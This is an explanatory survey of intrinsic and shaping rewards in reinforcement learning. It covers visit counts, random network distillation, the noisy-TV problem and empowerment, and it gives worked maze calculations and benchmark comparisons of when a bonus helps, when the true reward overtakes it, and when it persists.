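# Intrinsic rewards as proxy objectives in reinforcement learning: when they help, when the true reward overtakes them, and when they persist

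## What intrinsic rewards are and how they become proxy objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to act in an environment in ways that increase its total numerical reward. An intrinsic reward is an extra reward that the training code computes from the agent's own experience, such as a bonus for reaching a place the agent has never visited. Designers add one when the task reward comes too rarely to learn from. But the bonus measures something other than task success, so an agent that maximises the total reward can end up pursuing that proxy alongside the task or instead of it.

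### A small maze and the basic terms

A maze has one start square and two winding passages, each one square wide. The short passage reaches the goal after 12 squares, and the long one reaches a dead end after 30. At each step the agent moves north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The agent's policy is the rule that sets the probability of each move in each situation. An episode is one attempt at the maze, which begins at the start square and ends when the agent enters the goal or has made 30 moves. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move.

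The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal receives its reward of 1 on the twelfth move, so its return is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, divides the training algorithms into two families. Value methods such as Q-learning estimate the return that will follow each action in each state, called Q, and prefer the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that earned more than average. The usual policy-gradient method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

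The reward in this maze is sparse. An agent that moves at random reaches the goal in roughly one episode in 500, and every other episode returns exactly 0, which gives the algorithm no way to tell good moves from bad ones. Some benchmarks have much sparser rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game of traps and locked doors, a random agent finds the first key once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in a few million. Designers accept sparse rewards because they are easy to get right. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) points out that a reward given only at the goal is trivial to define, while a reward that guides every step takes expert knowledge and often produces unintended behaviour.

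### True reward, added reward and their sum

The 1 for entering the goal is the true reward, which defines the task. Most papers call it extrinsic reward, a term *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) associates with incentives that come from outside the agent and bear directly on the task. An added reward is any reward the designer uses alongside the true reward, or in its place, to help the agent learn. An intrinsic reward is an added reward that comes from the agent's own experience or internal state, such as one based on how new a square is to the agent. A shaping reward is an added reward that the designer writes to mark progress toward the task, such as one for getting closer to the goal.

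Papers draw this line in different places. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts as intrinsic the payments that teach a language model to put its answer between the right tags, on the ground that only correctness comes from the environment. By the definitions above those are shaping rewards, since a designer wrote them. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, cites an older analysis that found a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward and no difference in kind. The learning algorithm is indifferent in any case, because it usually receives one number per step. What it maximises is the mixed objective:

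J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + λbₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, E the average over episodes, rₜ the true reward at step t, bₜ the added reward and λ the weight. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) writes the objective this way and notes that setting λ to 0 leaves only the true reward.

The weight has no natural scale because it depends on the size of the added reward. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) multiplies the added rewards in small mazes by 0.003. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) reports that, in agents built on vision-language models, a weight of 0.5 on a curiosity reward distracts the agent, while too low a weight fails to get it past the obstacles to exploration. Burda and colleagues partly address the problem by dividing the added reward by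 a running estimate of how much its returns vary.

### The main kinds of added reward

The simplest intrinsic rewards use visit counts. The bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, so it is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. When states are screen images, almost none recurs exactly, so researchers use pseudo-counts instead. They fit a model that assigns a probability to each screen, then calculate how much seeing s once more would raise its probability, from ψ to ψ′. The pseudo-count is ψ(1 − ψ′)/(ψ′ − ψ). Seeing a familiar screen again barely raises its probability, so its pseudo-count is high.

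When visit counts accumulate over the whole of training, the bonus fades, and researchers disagree about whether that is good. Yuan lists it as a drawback because the agent loses its reason to explore, and describes Never Give Up, a method that adds a second memory, cleared at the start of each episode, so that familiar states earn a bonus again. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, want the bonus to reach zero once the agent understands its surroundings, because a lasting bonus may pull the final policy away from the best one for the task. Both concerns are valid at different stages of training, since the agent needs the bonus until it finds the goal, after which any remaining bonus competes with the goal.

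A second kind of intrinsic reward is based on prediction error. The agent learns a model f that predicts the next state s′ from the current state and action, and the bonus is the size of the error, ‖f(s, a) − s′‖. Errors shrink with experience, so the bonus is higher for unfamiliar states, but it also stays high where outcomes are random. Static on a television is always unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors has reason to keep watching it. This is the "noisy TV" problem. Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND), which avoids the problem by changing what is predicted. One neural network with random, frozen weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent has seen, and its squared error is the bonus. Because the numbers are a fixed function of the screen, randomness in the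 environment no longer generates reward by itself. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the game repeats some of the agent's actions at random, agents rewarded for mispredicting the next observation ended up oscillating across a boundary between two rooms, because they couldn't predict which side the next step would land on. Their mean final score was 400, compared with 8,152 with RND.

Empowerment rewards an agent for control over its next state. The bonus is the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state. If the agent chooses uniformly among its four moves, the bonus is 1.5 bits inside a passage of the maze, where those moves can take it forward, take it back or leave it in place, and only 0.81 bits at the dead end. This draws the agent toward places where its actions make a difference, whether or not the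 task requires going there.

Progress rewards are shaping rewards. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's version gives 1 − d/d_max at every step, where d is the distance to the goal and d_max is the largest possible distance. It guides the agent well but also rewards it for waiting near the goal. In the maze, with distance measured along the passages, an agent that stops one square short of the goal has 19 moves left in the episode. Waiting out those moves yields about 0.05 if the progress reward has a weight of 0.003, far less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but about 1.7 if the weight is 0.1. Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to wait by rewarding only the discounted change in such a score.

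Language models introduced another kind of intrinsic reward, based on confidence. The model produces its answer in tokens (pieces of words), choosing each from a probability distribution, and the reward is higher when those distributions are more sharply peaked. One formula listed in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) is the negative of the average entropy per token, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Another method samples many answers to the same question and gives a reward of 1 to each that agrees with the majority. These rewards replace the true reward entirely, because they are meant for training without an answer key. The proxy is agreement with what the model already tends to produce, which helps only as long as the answers the model is more confident in are also more likely to be correct.

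### Origins

The first intrinsic rewards were based on prediction error. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* proposed rewarding a controller whenever its model of the world mispredicted. As the model improves, the reward fades and the controller moves on, an effect he called boredom. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, a companion paper from the same year, points out that the reward never fades in a world with real randomness. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement in the model's reliability rather than the size of its error, and to add this reward to any external reward. In a test world of 100 states that reacted partly at random, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

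The term "intrinsically motivated" comes from psychology, where it describes activity that people or animals engage in for its own sake. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, music buttons and a toy monkey. The agent received an intrinsic reward for changes in light or sound, in proportion to how badly it had predicted them. When such a change occurred, the agent also began learning a reusable skill for causing it. The agent received the true reward only when the monkey cried out, which takes a sequence of 14 steps. Over 100 repetitions, agents with the intrinsic reward learned to make the monkey cry out much more easily than agents with the true reward alone.

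### The course of a typical run

In the maze, a visit-count bonus at first rewards the agent for moving in any direction, because every square is new. The agent explores both passages, and the number of different squares it enters per episode rises while the true return stays at zero. Once it eventually reaches the goal, the true reward competes with a bonus that is shrinking on the squares it has visited most, and the agent either settles on the short passage or keeps exploring the long one.

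Plotting the proxy measure per episode (such as squares or rooms visited) and the true return over the same training time shows which of these happened. The true return alone can mislead, because it can rise even when the true reward has no influence on the agent. Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the RND bonus and no true reward. One run found 21 rooms, and in one setting four runs out of five reached a best score of 6,700, because keys and doors lead to new rooms and also happen to score points. The scores then failed to stay high, since repeating a known interaction no longer earned the bonus. The curve of the added reward is also a poor guide, because it falls with familiarity whatever the agent is pursuing.

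The proxy behaviour can persist after the true reward takes over. In the playroom, the agent flicked the light on and off many times and continued after it stopped earning any reward for it, because the more difficult events need the light on at some points and off at others. Chentanez and colleagues could see this by inspecting the learned skills, but could not have seen it from just counting how often the agent switched the light.

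The true reward can also overtake the intrinsic reward only partially. RND agents that had collected every true reward they could reliably get often began interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The mixed objective adequately explains this behavior, because when no further true reward is within reach, even a tiny bonus determines what the agent does. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments still produce intrinsic reward because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

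### Three places where a proxy can persist

When an agent keeps pursuing the proxy, the cause may be the objective, the learning process or the trained agent, and the behaviour can look the same in all three cases.

Persistence in the objective means that the best policy for the mixed sum is a bad policy for the task. Suppose the added reward in the maze pays 1 for each square the agent enters for the first time in that episode, at a weight of 0.2. Walking straight to the goal earns a mixed return of 3.17, because the episode ends there after 12 new squares. Walking down the long passage to its dead end earns 5.21 without collecting the true reward. A detour through nine squares of that passage and back to the goal earns 4.37. More training does not help, and a better algorithm only finds the dead end more reliably. At a weight of 0.01, walking straight to the goal earns 1.01 and the dead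 end earns only 0.26.

Chen and colleagues point out that maximising the sum of the intrinsic and true rewards need not maximise the true reward, and they illustrate this with two Atari games. Adding RND helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, but in James Bond it did substantially worse than the true reward alone. The James Bond result is consistent with a biased objective, but the scores cannot prove one, because an agent that learned badly would also score low.

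Persistence in the learning process means that the mixed objective favours solving the task, but the agent does not learn to solve it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives the clearest case. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it also has three artificial "needs" that grow over time. Relieving these needs earns reward, but never more than 0.75 in total per episode, which is also the most an episode can be worth if the agent never reaches the goal. Metoyer turned a useless action into a button that sets all the needs to zero. On each of 200 sampled layouts, some route that pressed the button once or twice and then solved the maze was worth at least 1.46. Yet PPO agents with the button solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it. The calculation assumes a view of the whole maze, whereas the agents saw only a window of 7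 by 7 squares. This only slightly weakens the case, because the agents without the button had the same window and mostly succeeded, and the others could have done the same by not pressing the button.

Training can stall in this way without an added reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient in a simplified setting with a single decision and exact gradients, and proves that training can stall near mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. In the simplest version, the score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. If the average reward is 0.2, the score of a mediocre output with reward 0.5 and probability 0.3 grows at 0.09, while the score of an excellent output with reward 1 and probability 0.001 grows at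 0.0008, over a hundred times slower. An added reward that makes a mediocre behaviour common early in training can cause the same stall. The final agent then depends on the order of its experience as well as on the reward, which is called path dependence. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), on reinforcement learning in biology, describes it as falling into the basin of attraction of an earlier choice even when better options exist.

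A proxy persists in a trained agent if the agent still values it after the added reward is gone, even though the true reward alone would favour other behaviour. Morere and Ramos describe a modest version of this in value methods. The bonus for reaching new areas becomes part of the Q estimates and stays there, so agents over-explore and may oscillate between neighbouring states. Changing the bonus's weight affects only future rewards. If the bonus is switched off in the maze, the stored value of turning into the long passage still includes bonuses from thousands of earlier episodes until enough new visits correct it. This argument is based on how the algorithm works, and it concerns stale estimates that further experience can overwrite. It does not show whether a large neural network can keep a preference for the proxy despite further experience.

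## Deciding whether a task needs an added reward

An agent trained on the true reward alone has no proxy to keep pursuing. Adding one makes sense only when the agent would almost never find the true reward by chance and pursuing the proxy would take it through the states where the true reward lies.

### How rare is too rare

An agent must pass through 20 pairs of doors to reach a reward. In each pair, one door leads on and the other ends the attempt. An agent that picks doors at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or on average once in 1,048,576 attempts. Until it succeeds, every attempt returns 0, so it learns nothing from passing 19 doors rather than two. With a bonus for entering unfamiliar rooms, the agent earns something at the first correct door, learns to repeat that choice, and then has an even chance at the second. If it needs 100 successes at each door before the choice becomes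 reliable, it learns all 20 choices in about 4,000 attempts.

Novelty helps in this layout because every unfamiliar room is one step closer to the reward. Suppose instead that the 20 choices are switches on a safe that opens at only one setting. A random guess has the same odds as before, but the wrong settings are all equally new and offer no clue to the right one. An agent that never repeated a setting would still try about 524,000 on average, so novelty only halves the search compared with random guessing.

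Whether a reward is too rare also depends on how many attempts the designer can run. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator of an online strategy game that plays 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics processor (GPU) when the moves are random. A random attempt at the corridor lasts two doors on average, so at that speed 20 pairs would take a twentieth of a second. A robot that needed one second per door would take 24 days. Even at the simulator's speed, 40 pairs would take 14 hours and 60 would take about 1,700 years.

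### Gains and losses across Atari games

Across a varied set of tasks, the gains and losses from a novelty bonus roughly cancel. Chen and colleagues trained PPO on 61 Atari games with and without the RND bonus, at least five runs each, and compared the true returns late in training. The bonus helped in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond, but across all the games, the agent with the bonus beat the agent without it with probability 0.49 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.52).

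That probability counts every game equally and ignores the size of the difference. In the games where RND did better, its mean score was 385 (interval 86 to 757) on a scale where PPO without the bonus scores 1. Chen and colleagues picked those games by their outcome, which inflates the figure but is unlikely to inflate it by a factor of hundreds. An agent trained without a bonus that the task needs can therefore miss nearly all of the score it would have earned with it.

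They also built a small map on which the proxy leads agents away from the goal. The goal is at the top, and a corridor at the bottom contains objects that change position every episode, so it keeps producing novelty. Agents with RND explored the corridor and did worse than agents with only the true reward, which could usually find the goal.

The harm also depends on the weight given to the added reward. A weight that made the added and true rewards about equal in size greatly improved the RND agent in James Bond but made it worse in Yars' Revenge. No single setting helped consistently. EIPO, a method by Chen and colleagues that adjusts the balance during training, beat training on the true reward alone with probability 0.65.

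An earlier benchmark supported a similar conclusion with a different learning algorithm. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, added several bonuses to Rainbow, a strong value method, and compared them with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent makes a random move a small fraction of the time. The full version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), covers 60 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, while ε-greedy did poorly. In six other games classed as hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and in Gravitar they did clearly worse. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised a few scores and lowered others by about as much.

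Neither tuning nor training length explains the result. The researchers had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, but the overall result stayed the same when they retuned two of them on five other games. Extending training on the hard games from 200 million frames to a billion did not help the bonuses either. A stronger objection is that they tested the RND bonus without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it. But Chen and colleagues, who used PPO as Burda and colleagues had, also found an even split.

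Ali Taïga and colleagues attribute the missing gains to an outdated "hard" label. Researchers gave it to games that an older algorithm could not learn with ε-greedy exploration, but Rainbow can learn some of them that way. In Venture, for example, RND helped PPO but gave Rainbow no visible advantage. Whether a bonus is necessary therefore depends on the learner as well as the task.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

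Whether a task needs an added reward also depends on what the agent observes. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four intrinsic rewards with plain PPO in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and goals. When the agent received a compact code for each nearby square, a visit-count bonus learned fastest in all four environments, including a large key-and-door maze where plain PPO struggled. When the agent received the same view as an image, the count bonus failed in most of them because its method of grouping similar images missed the features that mattered. A bonus for varied actions held up better on images, but it caused needless exploration in two easy environments when the agent received the compact codes.

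DIAYN did worst of the four. It rewards an agent for practising skills that an observer could distinguish by looking at the states they lead to. Kayal and colleagues trained it for 25 million frames of skill practice and then 15 million with the true reward, but it still scored lower on average than PPO trained from scratch for 40 million. The agents favoured corners and other easily recognised places over the key, the door and the goal.

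Papers that introduce a new method usually report a gain from the bonus. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), a language-model agent learning to mix paints in a simulated science laboratory levelled off at a lower performance without its intrinsic reward. Halving the reward's weight, doubling it or substituting RND affected the speed and stability of learning but hardly changed the final level. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) reports faster learning and higher success with an empowerment bonus in five cube-manipulation and maze settings. In *PIMAEX* (2025), a study of several agents learning together, PPO with RND beat plain PPO, though the comparison covers only the best model of each type.

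These results are compatible with the even split on Atari, since researchers tend to test exploration methods on tasks where exploration is the main difficulty. Noise can still spoil the benefit on such tasks. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that agents with existing intrinsic rewards performed worse when the environment contained randomness, while agents rewarded for learning progress did well with and without it. Schmidhuber proposed much the same remedy in 1991.

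### A lead that shrank with more training

An added reward can also help for a while and then matter less. Straka and colleagues simulated Generals.io, a game in which two players expand across a grid they can only partly see, and the first to capture the other's base wins. The true reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a game between two copies of the agent lasts about 730 turns on average.

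Straka and colleagues trained four agents on this reward alone and four with an added shaping reward for gaining soldiers and territory relative to the opponent. The shaping was potential-based, so it left the best policy unchanged and could affect only learning. The shaped agents were behind on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training. After 24 hours they led by about 150 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours they led by about 90 points and won 65%.

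The four pairs behind this average differed widely. Two had drawn level by 48 hours (differences of +2 and −1), while in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage to narrow further with more training, but four pairs are too few to show that it disappears.

The final agent used no shaping and trained for seven days on four GPUs. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month deployment and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent by two of its developers used shaping and won 71.9% of games against a version without it. The final agent beat that one 22–1, and its only loss was due to a failed connection. Someone with one GPU and a day to train would still have good reason to use shaping.

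The final agent did need help with the sparse reward, because an untrained agent hardly ever captures a base at least 17 steps away. Straka and colleagues started training with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the gap in five stages, moving to the next stage once the agent won at least 60% of its games against an opponent making random moves. This made wins common early in training while still rewarding only winning.

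### When maximum novelty means less information

An agent that perfectly maximises an intrinsic reward may still fail to learn what matters. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this with an imaginary machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If it plays, the display keeps responding to button presses with digits and random colours, but never shows whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both cases, and it already knows the rule that generates the display.

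Three standard intrinsic rewards favour playing. Visit counts do so for every scoring period of at least 64 steps, because the display keeps producing varied observations, whereas a display that is off always shows the same thing. A reward for surprising observations favours playing because the random colours act like the noisy TV. Empowerment favours it because the buttons keep changing the digits.

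Yet inspection provides strictly more information than playing. An agent that inspected could use its own record to generate everything a playing agent might have seen, by simulating the display from the known rule and copying the alarm's history. A playing agent can only guess the missing answer, because the alarm may still ring later no matter how long it has been silent.

Rewards based on changes in belief do better, but some can still favour knowing less. Expected information gain favours inspection at every discount factor below 1. In a second example, the agent can learn four random bits at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain totals 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. A reward equal to the summed absolute change in the agent's probabilities totals 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second (1 for each bit), so it favours the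 second. Viteri and colleagues also prove that with finitely many possible worlds, each with some prior probability, total undiscounted information gain always rises when a policy becomes strictly more informative.

These theorems apply to agents that maximise only the intrinsic reward. An agent in training might try both options over many episodes, and a true reward that depended on the answer would favour inspection. But the argument still shows that a high intrinsic return is not evidence of good exploration.

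### When a limited agent does better with a different reward

The added rewards described so far were remedies for sparse rewards. In 2009 and 2010, Satinder Singh and colleagues made a more general case for adding a reward. They asked which reward would lead a particular agent in a particular environment to collect the most true reward, and called this the optimal reward problem.

An agent with unlimited memory, computing power and experience could do no better than to pursue the true reward. Real agents have limits, and a different reward can compensate for them. Suppose the agent in the maze from the previous section has only 100 episodes in which to learn. If it acts randomly and succeeds on average once per 500 episodes, it has an 18% chance of reaching the goal at least once. A visit-count bonus that sends it through both passages could raise its true return, even though the bonus rewards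 visiting less-explored states rather than reaching the goal.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, state the problem formally. Let η stand for the adjustable numbers in a reward function. Its quality is

G(η) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the true reward and the sum runs over the agent's whole training life instead of a single episode. The average covers different untrained agents and different tasks. The agent learns from the reward that η defines, while the true reward serves only to judge η.

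Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through candidate rewards, which is practical only for simple ones. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with two alternating updates. The first changes the policy to increase the mixed objective. The second calculates how a small change in η would have altered that policy update, and moves η in the direction that increases the true return. Adding the learned reward improved on the true reward alone in most of the 15 Atari games tested. The comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because they tried 24 settings of its two extra parameters and plotted the best results.

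In the 2020 study, the learned reward depended on the agent's entire training history. In one test, the agent had 200 episodes to find and exploit a hidden goal. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and from then on to go straight there. Visit-count and prediction-error bonuses kept it exploring after it had found the goal. In another test, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open any box. It learned to do this with the learned reward, but never with the true reward.

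A learned reward can also work for agents other than the one it was developed with. Zheng and colleagues found that theirs still worked when they changed what the agent's actions did or switched the agent to Q-learning. When nothing about the agent changed, though, a method that transferred a trained policy performed better because its agents did not start from scratch.

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, tested learned rewards on a simulated robot arm with only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn each task. On new variations of familiar tasks, such as a button in a different place, agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents with a detailed handwritten reward. The learned reward used only signals of success or failure at that stage, but Pappalardo and colleagues had needed the detailed rewards to develop it. The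 method therefore makes most sense when many similar tasks can reuse the learned reward. For a single new task, a designer would have to develop the reward before knowing whether it helped.

### Questions to ask before adding a reward

- How often does an untrained agent receive the true reward? Run it and count. If it fails in 10,000 independent attempts, the success rate is probably below 1 in 3,300 (the 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts). A fast simulator may still find enough successes at that rate.

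- Does the proxy lead to the true reward? Train for a while on the added reward alone and record how often the true reward turns up. If random moves find it just as often, the proxy is no use as a guide. A reward for partial progress also needs a check that it does not delay the full solution.

- Is there another way to make success common? The agent could start closer to the goal, as in Generals.io, or a stronger learning algorithm might make the bonus unnecessary.

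- Does the benefit last for the whole training budget? Compare the agent with one trained on the true reward alone, tune both with equal care, and look at individual runs as well as the average. A lead halfway through training may be gone by the end.

- What will the added reward still pay once the agent can reach the goal? If a detour or a delay earns more in the mixed objective than finishing the task, the weight is too high.

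## Calculating whether the true reward can overtake the proxy

The true reward can take over if finishing the task has a higher discounted value than collecting the added reward for as long as the episode lasts. A designer can estimate both values before training from the discount factor, the weight on the added reward and the rate at which the added reward shrinks.

### Finishing once or collecting forever

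Suppose an agent is next to a loop that pays a bonus b at every step. A goal worth 1 lies ten steps away, and reaching it ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The loop is worth

λb(1 + γ + γ² + …) = λb/(1 − γ) = 100λb

If we ignore bonuses collected on the way to the goal, looping yields a higher return than reaching the goal whenever λb exceeds about 0.009. A bonus less than a hundredth the size of the goal's reward can therefore keep the agent from finishing, because the agent can collect it indefinitely.

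With λ at 0.1 and a constant bonus of 1, the loop is worth 10 and the true reward never overtakes it. If the bonus is instead 1/√n on the nth visit, the loop is worth 10/√n, which drops below the goal's value of 0.904 after about 122 visits. An agent that has found the goal would then switch to it. This calculation assumes the bonus stays at its current level, but an agent that allowed for further fading would switch at the same point. Another step in the loop delays the goal by one step, which lowers its value by 0.01 × 0.904, or about 0.009, and the 122nd visit is the last whose weighted bonus exceeds that.

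For a goal with reward R at a distance of d steps, staying in the loop gives a higher discounted return than going to the goal if λb > (1 − γ)γᵈR. With the 1/√n bonus, going to the goal gives the higher return after about (λ/((1 − γ)γᵈR))² visits, so doubling the weight λ quadruples the number of visits needed.

| Weight | Discount | Steps to goal | Value of goal | Visits until the goal wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
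| 0.01 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.904 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.904 | 122 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.904 | 12,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.366 | 746 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 10 | 0.990 | 10,200 |

As the last row shows, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the value of a nearby goal but makes an endless loop worth ten times as much. Burda and colleagues used separate discount factors for the true reward and the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, where true rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Raising the true reward's factor to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the bonus's factor as well made it worse. The improvement fits the formula, since a reward 500 steps away is worth 0.007 at the lower factor and 0.61 at the higher one. The size of the gain is less certain, because a rerun of the best setting with ten new seeds gave very different scores.

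In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) used the same comparison to check a reward they had designed as a distraction. In their MysteryPath task, the agent has to find an invisible path to a goal worth 1, and any step off the path sends it back to the start. The agent also received the distracting reward, about 0.0008, each time it re-entered a known square. At a discount factor of 0.995, collecting this reward forever would yield at most 0.156, whereas the goal is still worth about 0.53 at the end of a 128-step episode. The best policy therefore ignores the distraction. Yet agents with memory succeeded in only 2–7% of episodes, compared with 14–20% for agents without memory. Training can therefore stall even when the calculation shows that the objective is sound.

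For the true reward to overtake the proxy, the weighted bonus has to fall below the threshold, either because the bonus runs out or because its weight is small enough from the start. The agent also has to find the goal before it stops exploring, since a goal it has never reached adds nothing to its value estimates. Finally, those estimates have to stop including old bonuses, because the agent acts on its learned value for the loop, which may differ from the reward the loop gives now.

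### Bonuses that never run out

The noisy television violates the requirement that the bonus runs out. Viteri and colleagues point out that if the bonus measures how surprising an observation is, its average equals the entropy of the agent's forecast. A fair coin therefore gives an average bonus of 1 bit per flip, even after the agent has learned the odds. In the example above, any weight over 0.009 on the bonus would keep the agent flipping the coin.

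*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both of the prediction-error bonuses it compared. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the agent in this experiment as switching channels forever instead of moving. But the original paper reports that some agents eventually collected the true reward consistently. This is possible even with a permanent bonus if the bonus's weighted level is below the threshold.

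RND is only partly immune to the noisy television. It doesn't reward an agent for failing to predict which screen comes next, but it still rewards the agent for seeing a new screen. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that when RND receives the television's raw pixels, each visit produces a new random pattern, so the bonus stays high, as it does with ordinary prediction error. The damage can be modest, though. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), agents using PPO with RND spent two to four times as long in the television room as agents trained to reach a single given goal. The RND agents' success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the single-goal agents.

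Caron and colleagues prove that a bonus equal to the information gained about the environment shrinks to zero as data accumulate, and that a policy's value under the mixed objective then approaches its value under the true reward alone. Prediction error has no such guarantee in a random environment. The proof assumes that the agent's prior allows for the true environment, and it describes a limit that training may not come close to. The bonus shrinks more slowly when the environment has more state and action dimensions or less smooth dynamics. If a bonus fell as 1/n^¼ instead of 1/√n, the 122 visits in the example would become about 15,000. In practice, some measured bonuses rise during training.

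### Bonuses that start afresh in each episode

A bonus that runs out within each episode can still be available throughout training if it resets when the next episode begins. In *Never Give Up* (2020), a state the agent has visited thousands of times earns the same per-episode bonus as a completely new one, as long as both are equally new within the current episode. The method multiplies this bonus by a second factor, based on novelty over the whole of training, to slowly discourage the agent from revisiting familiar states. Whether the true reward can overtake the combined bonus depends on how low the second factor can fall.

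If nothing reduces the bonus across episodes, the best policy depends on the bonus's weight, λ, and not on how long the agent trains. In the maze with the two passages, the agent earns λ for each square that is new in the episode. When λ is below about 0.022, the best policy is to walk straight to the goal. Between 0.022 and 0.095, it is to take the nine-square detour and reach the goal on the last permitted move. Above 0.095, it is to walk to the dead end.

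The middle range is hard to spot from the success rate, because the agent reaches the goal every time. It would show up in the episode length, which is 30 steps instead of 12.

### Tasks that end on success

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an uncorrected novelty bonus can make novelty worth more than completing the task. The risk is greatest when completion ends the episode, because an agent that finishes gives up every bonus it could still have collected.

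Suppose that reaching the goal in the first example returned the agent to the loop instead of ending the episode. The agent would then give up only eleven steps of bonuses per trip to the goal, and staying in the loop would yield a higher return only if λb exceeded about 0.086. That threshold is nearly ten times higher than before, although the goal and the bonus are the same.

Burda and colleagues made a similar change for a different reason. They calculated the bonus return as if it continued past the end of the game, but stopped the true return there. Otherwise, they argued, an agent that died attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach a secret room would lose all future bonuses, which could make it too cautious to try. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when the bonus return continued past the end of the game. The researchers did not extend the true return because an agent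 could then collect a reward near the start, die deliberately and repeat.

### A goal the agent never finds

In the 2D navigation task by Chen and colleagues, the agent sees only a 5 by 5 pixel window and earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal. Randomly placed dots in a corridor kept RND agents from the goal, and these agents did worse than agents without a bonus on average over five runs.

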